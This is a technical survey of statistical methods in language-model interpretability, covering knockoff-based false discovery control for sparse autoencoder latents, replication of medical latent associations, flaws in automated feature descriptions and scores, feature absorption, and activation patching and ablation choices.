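Enkhbayar corrected the sentiment search with Model-X knockoffs, a method designed for variables that are related to one another. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same relationships to the other latents as the original does, but the computer generates it without looking at the labels, so it can't add any information about sentiment. A real latent that predicts sentiment no better than its own knockoff gives no reason to believe in it. The steps were:

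1. From the 4,096 sentences, estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which records how each pair of the 512 latents varies together.
2. Generate the knockoffs as X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + noise. X holds the centered latent values, with one row per sentence, and S is a small number s times the identity matrix I. The noise follows a bell curve with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. Each knockoff then has the same variance as its original and the same covariance with every other latent, while its covariance with its own original is lower by s.
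3. Train one classifier to predict the label from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
4. Give each latent the score W = |its weight| − |its knockoff's weight|.
5. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select every latent with W ≥ t.

If a latent adds nothing, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones are above t. The extra 1 makes the estimate cautious, and the rule with this addition is called knockoff+. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it. For the fraction to stay within 0.1, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower.

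The correction should still be for 512 latents, even though they were selected earlier as the most active of 32,768. That selection did not use the labels, so it did not favor latents that happened to match them. It does limit the scope of the result to those 512 latents.

The method's reliance on a bell curve is a more serious weakness. Enkhbayar lists freedom from any assumption of normality among the method's contributions, but according to the paper's abstract, its guarantee depends on a Gaussian surrogate, a bell-curve approximation to the latents. The approximation is poor because latent 26371 is inactive on about 95% of inputs and latents of this type are never negative, whereas a knockoff made by this recipe takes small positive and negative values almost everywhere. Originals and knockoffs match in variance and covariance but are not interchangeable, so the true error rate could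 be higher or lower than 10%. Shuffling the labels and running the procedure again would be a partial check, since originals and knockoffs should then win equally often. The knockoffs also contain random noise, and Enkhbayar reports only one seed, so it is unknown how many of the 129 would be selected again with another draw.

Several of the paper's conclusions go further than the method supports. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the 10% is an average over repetitions, not a limit on this list. The paper also describes the other 75% of the latents as noise or spurious correlations. Failing a test is weak evidence that a latent is noise, particularly here, because a latent that largely duplicates another may get little weight in a joint classifier. The paper calls latents with strongly negative scores actively misleading, but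 the method uses negative scores as its sample of what chance produces.

Enkhbayar also offers a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.40 as confirmation. This is the average W of the selected latents divided by the average absolute value of W among the rest, and the paper calls a ratio of 2 to 3 the usual mark of a meaningful result. But the latents were selected by their W, which raises the ratio even when the values are noise. Selecting the top quarter of a set of random numbers from a normal distribution gives a ratio of about 2. The observed ratio is well above that, but noise can nearly meet the paper's benchmark. The training accuracy of 77.4% is no better as confirmation, and the paper describes the classifier behind it once as using only the selected latents and once as using all the latents together with their knockoffs.

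### What a corrected association leaves open

Even perfect knockoffs could only establish an association with the human labels, and Enkhbayar accepts that this does not show causal importance. Guo and colleagues selected latents for a range of tasks using a test of association followed by the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They then set single latents to zero and compared the change in the model's output with two predictions. A linear probe, which relies on association, predicted the direction of the change correctly in 17% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. (These figures count a prediction of no change as wrong, which is partly why they are below 50%.) Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to a small change in the activation, were correct in 91% to 97% of cases. The probe did this much worse even though the latents had been selected with a correction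 for multiple tests. Such a correction also would not have removed the "reasoning" latents that Ma and colleagues could activate by inserting a few words, because those latents' association with reasoning text was not a chance result.

A researcher can instead apply the correction to the interventions. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tested 89 latents of GPT-2 small by switching them off while the model completed sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is "Ann". Khera measured the evidence with e-values, which work like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that a latent matters. If it doesn't matter, the bets make no profit on average, so a large sum is evidence that it does. This holds whenever the gambler stops, so the researcher can check the results after every batch and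 stop early without raising the error rate. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because a researcher who keeps adding data until the result is significant will eventually get a significant result even if the latent doesn't matter.

A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values controls the false discovery rate at level q, however the tests depend on each other. In its basic form, it reports the top k of K latents if the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(k·q). With K = 89 and q = 0.05, Khera found six latents, so each needed an e-value of at least 89 / (6 × 0.05), or about 297. Five of the six already had published interpretations that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs found none on the same data. This may be due more to the selection rule than to the latents, because knockoff+ with a target of 0.05 must select at least 20 latents or none.

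In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied e-values to claims about a model's behavior rather than its internals. They had AI investigators question other models and report patterns, such as the dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English. The researchers then tried to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries. When the investigators relied on their own judgment, between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. Reserving half of the queries for testing and applying the e-value correction lowered the false share to around the target of 10%, but also lost 36% of the true discoveries. The researchers' method, DISCO, found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target, because it corrects for the number of hypotheses actually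 tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance.

### A full pipeline with patients as its subject

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding early signs of disease in medical records and covers most of the knowledge discovery process. The researchers used neural networks to turn abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results into lists of numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the lists from 14,652 patients at one site. This produced 4,285 latents. They compared each latent with 141 diagnoses that patients received one to four years after the scan, a total of 604,185 pairs. At the 0.05 level, chance alone would have produced about 30,000 hits. They used the Bonferroni threshold of 8.28 × 10⁻⁸ and kept 4,463 associations with higher risk, involving 397 latents.

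They then froze the autoencoders, so that each latent was computed the same way for every patient, and retested the 4,463 associations on other patients using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%. In another 3,667 patients from their own institution, 69.3% of the associations replicated. At a second site with 17,224 patients, 74.3% did. At a third site, in another state, 54.7% of those from scans and reports replicated, and there were too few laboratory results to test the rest. Some of the failures probably reflect small samples or differences in how hospitals record diagnoses. Of the 32 associations for a metastatic cancer latent, 25 replicated at the original institution, 26 at the second site, and none at the third.

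The team also re-estimated the size of each effect in the held-out patients. One latent, which the team interpreted as cirrhosis with swollen veins, predicted liver cancer with an odds ratio of 2.45 at the original site, meaning that the odds of the disease were 2.45 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the latent. The odds ratios in the other three groups were 2.55, 1.73 and 1.64. The two lower figures may mean that selection inflated the original estimate, but they could also reflect differences between the patients.

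An association can replicate in new patients and still have an uninteresting explanation. For example, fluid in the abdomen predicts liver cancer because cirrhosis can cause both. Holland and colleagues therefore adjusted each association for six patient characteristics, such as age and smoking, and for up to ten related latents. Only 26.8% of the 4,463 associations remained at the original site, a much larger loss than in most of the retests. The latent for abdominal fluid lost 54 of its 68 associations. Neither the Bonferroni correction nor the test on held-out patients could have revealed these losses.

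The team also compared its findings with what doctors already knew, which corresponds to the last step of the 1996 process. An AI agent screened 342,647 medical papers and extracted 411 published markers for 21 of the outcomes. For each outcome, the researchers used data from the original site to select the ten best latents and the ten best published markers. In the held-out patients, 64.8% of the latents' associations replicated, compared with 41.2% of those for the published markers.

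All these claims concern patients. If a latent predicts liver cancer, a doctor can use it whether or not the network that reads the scans relies on it. Holland and colleagues did not intervene on those networks, and they do not claim that the latents reveal causes of disease. As in Enkhbayar's search, their evidence is association with something outside the network, but here the claims are also about the world outside the network.

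### When more data are nearly free

Holland and colleagues had to find real patients, but someone studying a language model can generate another million sentences. Small samples are then much less of a problem, but even very weak correlations can become significant. A correlation of r in n sentences is about r·√n standard errors from zero, and the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 latents is about 4.8 standard errors. A correlation of 0.01, which accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variance, reaches that threshold with roughly 230,000 sentences. With enough text, most latents will probably be significantly associated with sentiment, if only because positive and negative reviews differ slightly in length or vocabulary.

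In an ordinary database of 581,012 records on forest vegetation, Webb found more than a million rules that passed a significance threshold of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Chance does not plausibly explain most of them, but there are too many to use.

With samples of this size, the p-value is not very informative, and the researcher needs to check whether the effect is large compared with a meaningful baseline. As a baseline, Tiwari and colleagues removed 28 random latents, which flipped 1% of the model's answers, compared with 12% for their selected latents. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the hard cases are effects that are large relative to chance but no larger than in a network with random weights.

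Generated data also raise the question of what population the sample represents. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2019) defines a false discovery as a pattern present in the sample but not in the population it came from. If a program writes a million reviews from one template, the population is the set of reviews that template can produce. The results will be very precise but may not apply to anything people actually write. Madras and colleagues likewise caution that their behavior patterns may not extend beyond the way the prompts were generated.

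### Exploration, confirmation and registered plans

Researchers disagree about whether exploratory work needs these corrections. Webb used to think it did not. He considered pattern discovery "inherently statistically unsound", and thought that a correction would throw away too many real patterns and that users should treat the output as hypotheses to test independently. He changed his mind when he saw that the independent test could be automated with holdout data, and that many patterns survive even a very strict correction.

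Two recent papers on AI systems, neither about model internals, illustrate the disagreement over whether to correct for multiple tests. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports 18 significance tests without correction. It tells readers to treat every p-value as exploratory, and argues that a mechanical correction would be no more honest than reporting each result with its effect size and standard error. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) applies a single Benjamini-Hochberg correction to all 42 of its exploratory tests across three language models.

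Correcting for the number of tests seems better whenever a paper reports p-values. With 18 tests and no real effects, about one result would be significant by chance, and a reader couldn't tell which. The strongest finding in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* has a p-value below 0.0001 and would survive a Bonferroni correction for 18 tests. A researcher who only wants to decide which latents to examine next has less need of a correction, since it leaves the ranking by p-value unchanged, but should not report the top-ranked latents as confirmed. Because new text is so easy to obtain, there is usually no good reason not to test those latents on it.

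Any correction depends on an accurate count of the tests, and readers can't see the ones that a researcher ran and dropped. In a search for features, these might include tests on other layers, dictionaries, label sets and thresholds. Pre-registration addresses this by having researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for such plans, motivated by the worry that when experiments are cheap, researchers will try many analyses that never appear in the finished paper. Researchers using the template state which analyses are confirmatory and fix the outcome, statistical test and decision rule for each. They also describe their pilot runs and say in advance how they will handle malformed answers and refusals. Such a plan would make the reported number of tests in a sentiment search credible.

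The date of a study's plan has to be verifiable. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a machine-learning study, describes itself as exploratory, although it had a written plan and published a digital fingerprint of its settings. The fingerprint proves that the settings match the data but not that they came before the data, and the researchers had chosen their main estimator after the fact. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a pre-registered study of circuits, the researchers committed their plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible result.

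## How features are given meanings and how those meanings are tested

A researcher with a registered plan, a corrected test and fresh sentences could confirm that latent 8905 of Pythia-70M is associated with the labels on film reviews, but would still not know what the latent represents. Working that out is part of the interpretation step of the knowledge discovery process, which was missing from Enkhbayar's search. This step is easier for analysts at a bank, because the rules they mine already contain words such as "income" and "debt". A latent has only an index number and a direction, so someone has to describe it in words, and that description can be wrong even if the association is real.

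### From activating texts to a score

Dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, according to *DECODE* (2026), which is too many for people to inspect, so language models write most of the descriptions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adapted a method that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons:

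1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and record the latent's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations and show five of them, with the numbers, to GPT-4. Ask it to describe when the latent is active.
3. Give the description to a second model, GPT-3.5, with five other high-activation fragments and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation at each token.
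4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the latent's auto-interpretability score.

One latent's description, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", scored 0.55. For another, GPT-4 wrote "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11, so the description was no help.

Predicting activations token by token is called simulation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) compares it with two simpler tests. In detection, the scoring model reads whole fragments and decides which activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees a fragment with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

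### Right about the strongest activations, wrong about the rest

Suppose a latent is active on 500 of 50,000 fragments from film reviews. In each of the 20 fragments that activate it most strongly, the reviewer complains that the film wasted time or money, so the labelling model writes "complaints about wasted time or money". But only 60 of the 500 fragments contain such a complaint. The other 440 mention time or money neutrally, for example by giving a film's running time or budget. The latent is also inactive on 240 other complaints of this kind in the corpus, which are worded differently.

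A detection test then applies the description to five more of the top 20 fragments and five random ones. The description is right about the top five. It is wrong about a random fragment only if that fragment is one of the 680 exceptions (440 that activate the latent without fitting the description, and 240 that fit without activating it), which has a 1.36% chance of happening, so the description has about a 93% chance of a perfect score. But it covers only 12% of the fragments that activate the latent (60 of 500), which is its recall. Its precision, the share of fragments fitting the description that activate the latent, is only 20% (60 of 300).

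Many studies show people the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, and so cannot penalize a description for being too broad. They imagine a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Both "animal" and the correct description, "pet", get perfect recall. Precision cannot penalize a description for being too narrow, so "dog" gets a perfect score on that measure.

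They then tested 18 measures by taking a correct description and either deleting half of the entries in the record of which inputs it covers or adding false ones. A sound measure should give a lower score each time. Only five passed both tests, including ordinary correlation and F1, which combines precision and recall. But correlation failed when they computed it on a mixture of top and random examples, as in the method above.

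Cunningham and colleagues knew about this problem and considered random fragments the better test in principle, but their samples had only 640 tokens, and for most latents a random sample of that size would contain no strong activation. On random fragments alone, their latents scored much lower but still beat neurons and other directions, especially in the early layers. They expected these random-only scores to be too low, and the mixed scores are probably too high. A better design would sample from every level of activation, and separately from texts that fit the description.

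### One neuron in four corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a description can also depend on where the examples come from. They ran BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the Quora sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, characters took something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one source would have had a clear and confident interpretation of the neuron.

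To find out how common this is, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they shared a pattern. Some sets held the top sentences for one of 25 neurons or one of 33 random directions, and 29 sets were random selections. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random selections. Across the four sources, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

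The result for random directions is the most informative, because nobody chose those directions for their meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it to how BERT's activations are arranged. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and resemble each other. Sentences from each source also occupy their own region, so the same direction leads to a different cluster in each source. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported nearly three times as many per set as another.

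BERT may still have some consistent directions. The team checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron. In any single source, this held for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four sources for 1.9% of pairs, which is few but far more than chance would produce across all four.

The team advises testing every interpretation on several data sets. A researcher who describes a latent using film reviews should look at its strongest activations in news or fiction before calling it "negative sentiment". If the pattern disappears there, the latent may still track something real within film reviews, but the description needs to include that limit.

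The second corpus can even have the same content as the first. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Karne selected latents of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and whose published descriptions named a topic, such as "Olympic athletes". At the deepest layer tested, these latents were inactive on 7% of English paraphrases but on 26% of the same sentences in Serbian Latin and 35% in Serbian Cyrillic. The selection required the latents to respond to English, which partly explains the gap between English and Serbian but not the gap between the two alphabets, where the words are identical. In a manual check, most of the descriptions did fit their own top examples.

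### Missed cases and false alarms

A researcher can also start from the description and look for texts that should activate the neuron. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, did this for descriptions GPT-4 had written of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 from the best 0.6%, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. If the neuron was inactive on one of these, they counted a false alarm. They also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron, and counted a missed case whenever the description did not cover the token.

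On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the tokens that activated the neurons. The neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". Among these 300 neurons, higher simulation scores were not associated with greater accuracy, but the sample contained only high scores, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

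Vague wording also makes a description hard to refute, because the tester has to decide what would count against it. More than 30% of the descriptions in the full collection contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear how far such wording extends. A description like "mentions of pizza and related food items" may or may not cover mozzarella or lasagna.

### Feature absorption

Some false alarms result directly from how sparse autoencoders learn. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that appear to detect a word's first letter. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 for that concept. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe finds the S in the model's activations. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short",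 is active instead.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. A dictionary with one latent for each concept needs both latents at value 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favors the second, in which the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption because the specific latent has absorbed the general concept.

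The same effect appeared in artificial data built from four known concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the general concept became inactive whenever the specific concept was present.

To check that latent 1085 in Gemma carries the missing information, they set it to zero, which greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Setting it to zero had little effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

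A list of latent 6510's top examples would not reveal the gap, since every word on it may well start with S. To find the gap, a researcher needs a separate way to identify words that start with S, such as a probe or the spelling itself. This is easy for letters but difficult for a concept like deception, where an unexplained gap would also matter much more. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training method that reduces absorption. Adding it to existing designs did not significantly change their auto-interpretability scores, as one would expect if those scores do not reflect absorption.

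### How far the scores depend on the description

A scoring model might do well without using the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents with their descriptions and scores. The site had cut most of its activating examples so that the strongest activation fell on the ninth of 17 tokens. Chen therefore tried a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Averaged over activating and non-activating examples, the rule was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

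Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks on the non-activating examples were in random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0% and its lead would not be statistically significant. A rule that only counts the reconstructed marks, regardless of their positions, still reached 96.9%.

There is little sign that the language models used the first trick, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But an accuracy of 84% is poor evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can do better. Chen also found that delphi, a widely used scoring program, takes 10 of its 50 test examples from the set it shows to the labelling model, even though descriptions should be tested on held-out data.

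Chen's remedy is to cut the examples at random points and compare each score with the score after shuffling the descriptions among the latents. On such examples, one commercial scoring model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it had the real descriptions and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones, so the descriptions do contain information about the latents. The same model averaged 0.478 on the website's examples, so those examples apparently made the descriptions look better than they were.

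Scores can also change from one run to the next. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the scoring for about 250 latents in each of two models, using new random examples from the same corpus, and estimated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. The share was essentially zero for simulation, and for detection it was 18% in one model and 7% in the other. The ten best latents in one run overlapped with the ten best in the next about as much as two random selections would. Rewording the descriptions changed simulation and detection scores little but changed fuzzing scores a lot, which is worrying for a test of meaning.

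Average scores were much steadier, with the average detection score for one model staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. An average may therefore be usable for a whole dictionary even if the score for a single latent is mostly noise. Chen's results for single latents are more encouraging. With a different scoring model, 49 latents ranked similarly on the website's examples and the randomly cut ones (rank correlation of 0.73). The instability may therefore depend on the scoring procedure, and researchers can check their own procedure by scoring the same latents twice.

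Researchers often validate the scoring model by comparing its answers with people's. In *C²R*, GPT-5-mini agreed with human judges 97.3% of the time when predicting from descriptions whether latents would be active. This supports using the model in place of people, but both may make the same wrong prediction from a bad description. Chen also cites work in which autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored well on these metrics.

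### When the labelling model already knows the answer

Researchers have started to give more of the interpretation to AI agents that design their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six circuits from published studies and asked it to work out what each component does. Another model then compared its answers with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but a simpler system that read a fixed set of results once, without running its own experiments, did about as well.

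Without giving Claude any results, the researchers then asked what it knew about one of the circuits, the one for sentences in which one person gives something to another. Claude listed the specific components and the role of each, evidently from its training text. The team could easily have missed this prior knowledge, because Claude had not mentioned recognizing the task during the analysis and its descriptions had mostly avoided the published terms.

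To test how much the agent relied on memory, researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then fell sharply, so memory alone cannot explain its answers. Below that level, the agent may have been using the remaining unscrambled results or filling the gaps from memory, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

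The published answers were not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one component of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published description would have lost marks.

A related problem affects systems in which a language model reads another model's activations and answers questions about them. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such systems on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the better system was right 64% of the time. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text instead of the activations. In a further test, the two models had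 learned different facts, and the reading model's answers often reflected what it had learned itself rather than what the other model had learned.

These systems do not label latents, but a labelling model can make the same error. It receives the text as well as the activations, so it may describe what the text is about instead of what the latent responds to. A simple check would be to shuffle the activations among the texts before asking for a description.

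### From activation to use

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their descriptions suggest. For neurons described as "years", for example, they would run the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replace the neurons' values with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, and varied how many neurons they replaced.

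On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than replacing random ones. Replacing neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. So the model was using information in these layers, but the descriptions were a poor guide to where it was. The team found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so part of the problem may be the choice of single neurons as the unit of analysis, not the descriptions.

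With sparse autoencoders also, what activates a latent can differ from what the latent does to the model's output. *From Input to Output* (2026) found that the two usually differed, even among latents with reliable descriptions of both. A good score on a broad and fair sample of texts shows only that a description predicts where a latent is active in texts of that kind. The description "complaints about wasted money" could earn such a score even if the latent had no influence on whether the model judges a review to be negative.

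## Intervening on the model

A researcher can test whether a latent described as "complaints about wasted money" influences a model's verdict on a review by running the model on the same review twice, changing the latent's value the second time, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Analysts with a stored database can't do this. Suppose a shop's records show that customers with a discount code spent more. The shop may have sent most of the codes to its keenest customers, who would have spent more anyway, and the analysts can't rerun last year without the codes. The shop could send codes at random in a new experiment, but this would take months and cost money.

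McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that causal analysis of a neural network has almost the opposite difficulties from causal analysis elsewhere. Researchers know every parameter, can read every activation and can intervene as often as they like, but they don't know what the parts mean or which parts to treat as units.

Rerunning the model with a component's activations overwritten rules out confounding between that component and the output on that input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may play no part in refusing, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If a researcher overwrites the activations and the output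 changes, that concept can't explain the change, because the earlier layers computed the same thing in both runs. Other questions remain open, such as what the activations represent, by what route they affected the output, and whether they would have the same effect on other text.

### Activation patching in three runs

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, explains it with two prompts about landmarks:

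1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and store the activation of the component under study.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome", and record the output.
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one and let the rest of the computation continue.

Researchers often score the output by the difference between two logits, which are the numbers the model computes for each possible next token and then converts into probabilities. A difference of d means that one token is eᵈ times as likely as the other. Suppose the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is 5.0 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −4.0 on the Colosseum prompt, and that the patched run gives 2.0. The effect of the patch is

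score with the patch − score without it = 2.0 − (−4.0) = 6.0

Before the patch, "Rome" was about 55 times as likely as "Paris", and after it, "Paris" was about 7 times as likely as "Rome". The log-odds of the two answers differ by 9.0 between the unpatched runs, so patching this component alone closes two thirds of the gap.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that researchers can compute this effect exactly for a fixed prompt and a fixed replacement, although the same component's effect varies a great deal from prompt to prompt. The main drawback is the amount of computation, according to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), because each component needs a separate run at each position. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, so patching each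 head separately at every token of a ten-token prompt takes 1,440 runs.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behavior of interest "clean" and the altered prompt "corrupted". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary, while denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. The landmark example is a denoising test if the behavior of interest is answering "Paris".

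Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose two components both carry the identity of the landmark, and later layers answer "Paris" if either one indicates the Eiffel Tower. Noising one component changes nothing because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the later layers instead need both components, noising either one destroys the answer, and denoising one alone restores nothing. *PatchLens* concludes too quickly from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere, because the patched component may have held that information but had no effect without the other component.

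The same choice arises with whole circuits. A researcher can run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that these tests are not equivalent. Restoring the circuit's components in a corrupted run can also let clean information flow out of those components through connections that aren't part of the circuit.

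Joshi and colleagues argue that patching cannot establish necessity, because necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, and that depends on what one holds fixed. They still recommend testing in both directions as a practical step. Their position on necessity seems too strict for a deterministic network. Once we specify the replacement and what to hold fixed, running the model again shows what would have happened on that prompt. Choosing the specification is harder, because "without the component" can mean many things.

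### Ablation, steering and interchange

In ablation, the researcher tries to remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, and observes how the output changes with α. If adding a direction reliably makes a model refuse requests, the researcher can use it to control refusal. But Joshi and colleagues warn that the model may not use that direction as its own variable for refusal, because the direction may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model's normal computation doesn't take.

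An interchange intervention is a patch whose result the researcher predicts in advance. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement, matches its variables to activations, and uses the algorithm to work out what the answer should be if one variable took its value from another input. Huang and colleagues tested neurons labeled "years" this way, with "2001" as the predicted answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches that give the predicted answer. This test is more demanding than checking whether the output changed, because merely damaging the computation would rarely produce the predicted answer.

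### What to put in the component's place

Miller and colleagues describe four common replacements for an ablated activation:

- zero;
- the value that results from adding random noise to the input;
- the average over a set of prompts;
- the value from another prompt, which makes the ablation a form of patching.

Zero is an arbitrary choice, and both zero and noise can push the model far from its usual activations. The other two remove only what varies among the prompts. If every prompt is a sentence in which one person gives something to another, the average keeps whatever the component contributes to ordinary grammar and loses only the information about particular names. A test against this average is therefore easier for a circuit to pass than a test against zero, because the average already includes the grammatical contribution.

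Miller and colleagues found that small changes of this kind often alter a published circuit's faithfulness score significantly. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method. Researchers also choose whether to keep all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components or only those that the search selected. In Makou and colleagues' experiments on copying a sequence of tokens, keeping all of them raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without a full description of the ablation.

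Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the different replacements on a single scale. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. The midpoint, 2.5, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. For a replacement value v, the dose is

(v − 2.5) / 1.5

The original value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0, and the value from the false statement −1. Setting the neuron to zero is meant to delete its signal, but it gives a dose of −1.67, well past the value for "false". If the average over the data set is 3, mean ablation gives a dose of +0.33 and leaves a third of the signal in place. Two researchers could therefore report very different effects for the same neuron if one used zero and the other used the mean.

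### Activations the model never produces

Replacing part of an activation can create a combination that never occurs when the model runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this will eventually happen for most shapes that the natural activations could form. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real models, and each produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. They point out that this doesn't make the results wrong, since a difference along a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, for example, usually does no harm.

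They also constructed a small network in which it does matter. Each activation has four numbers (a, b, c, d), which feed three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

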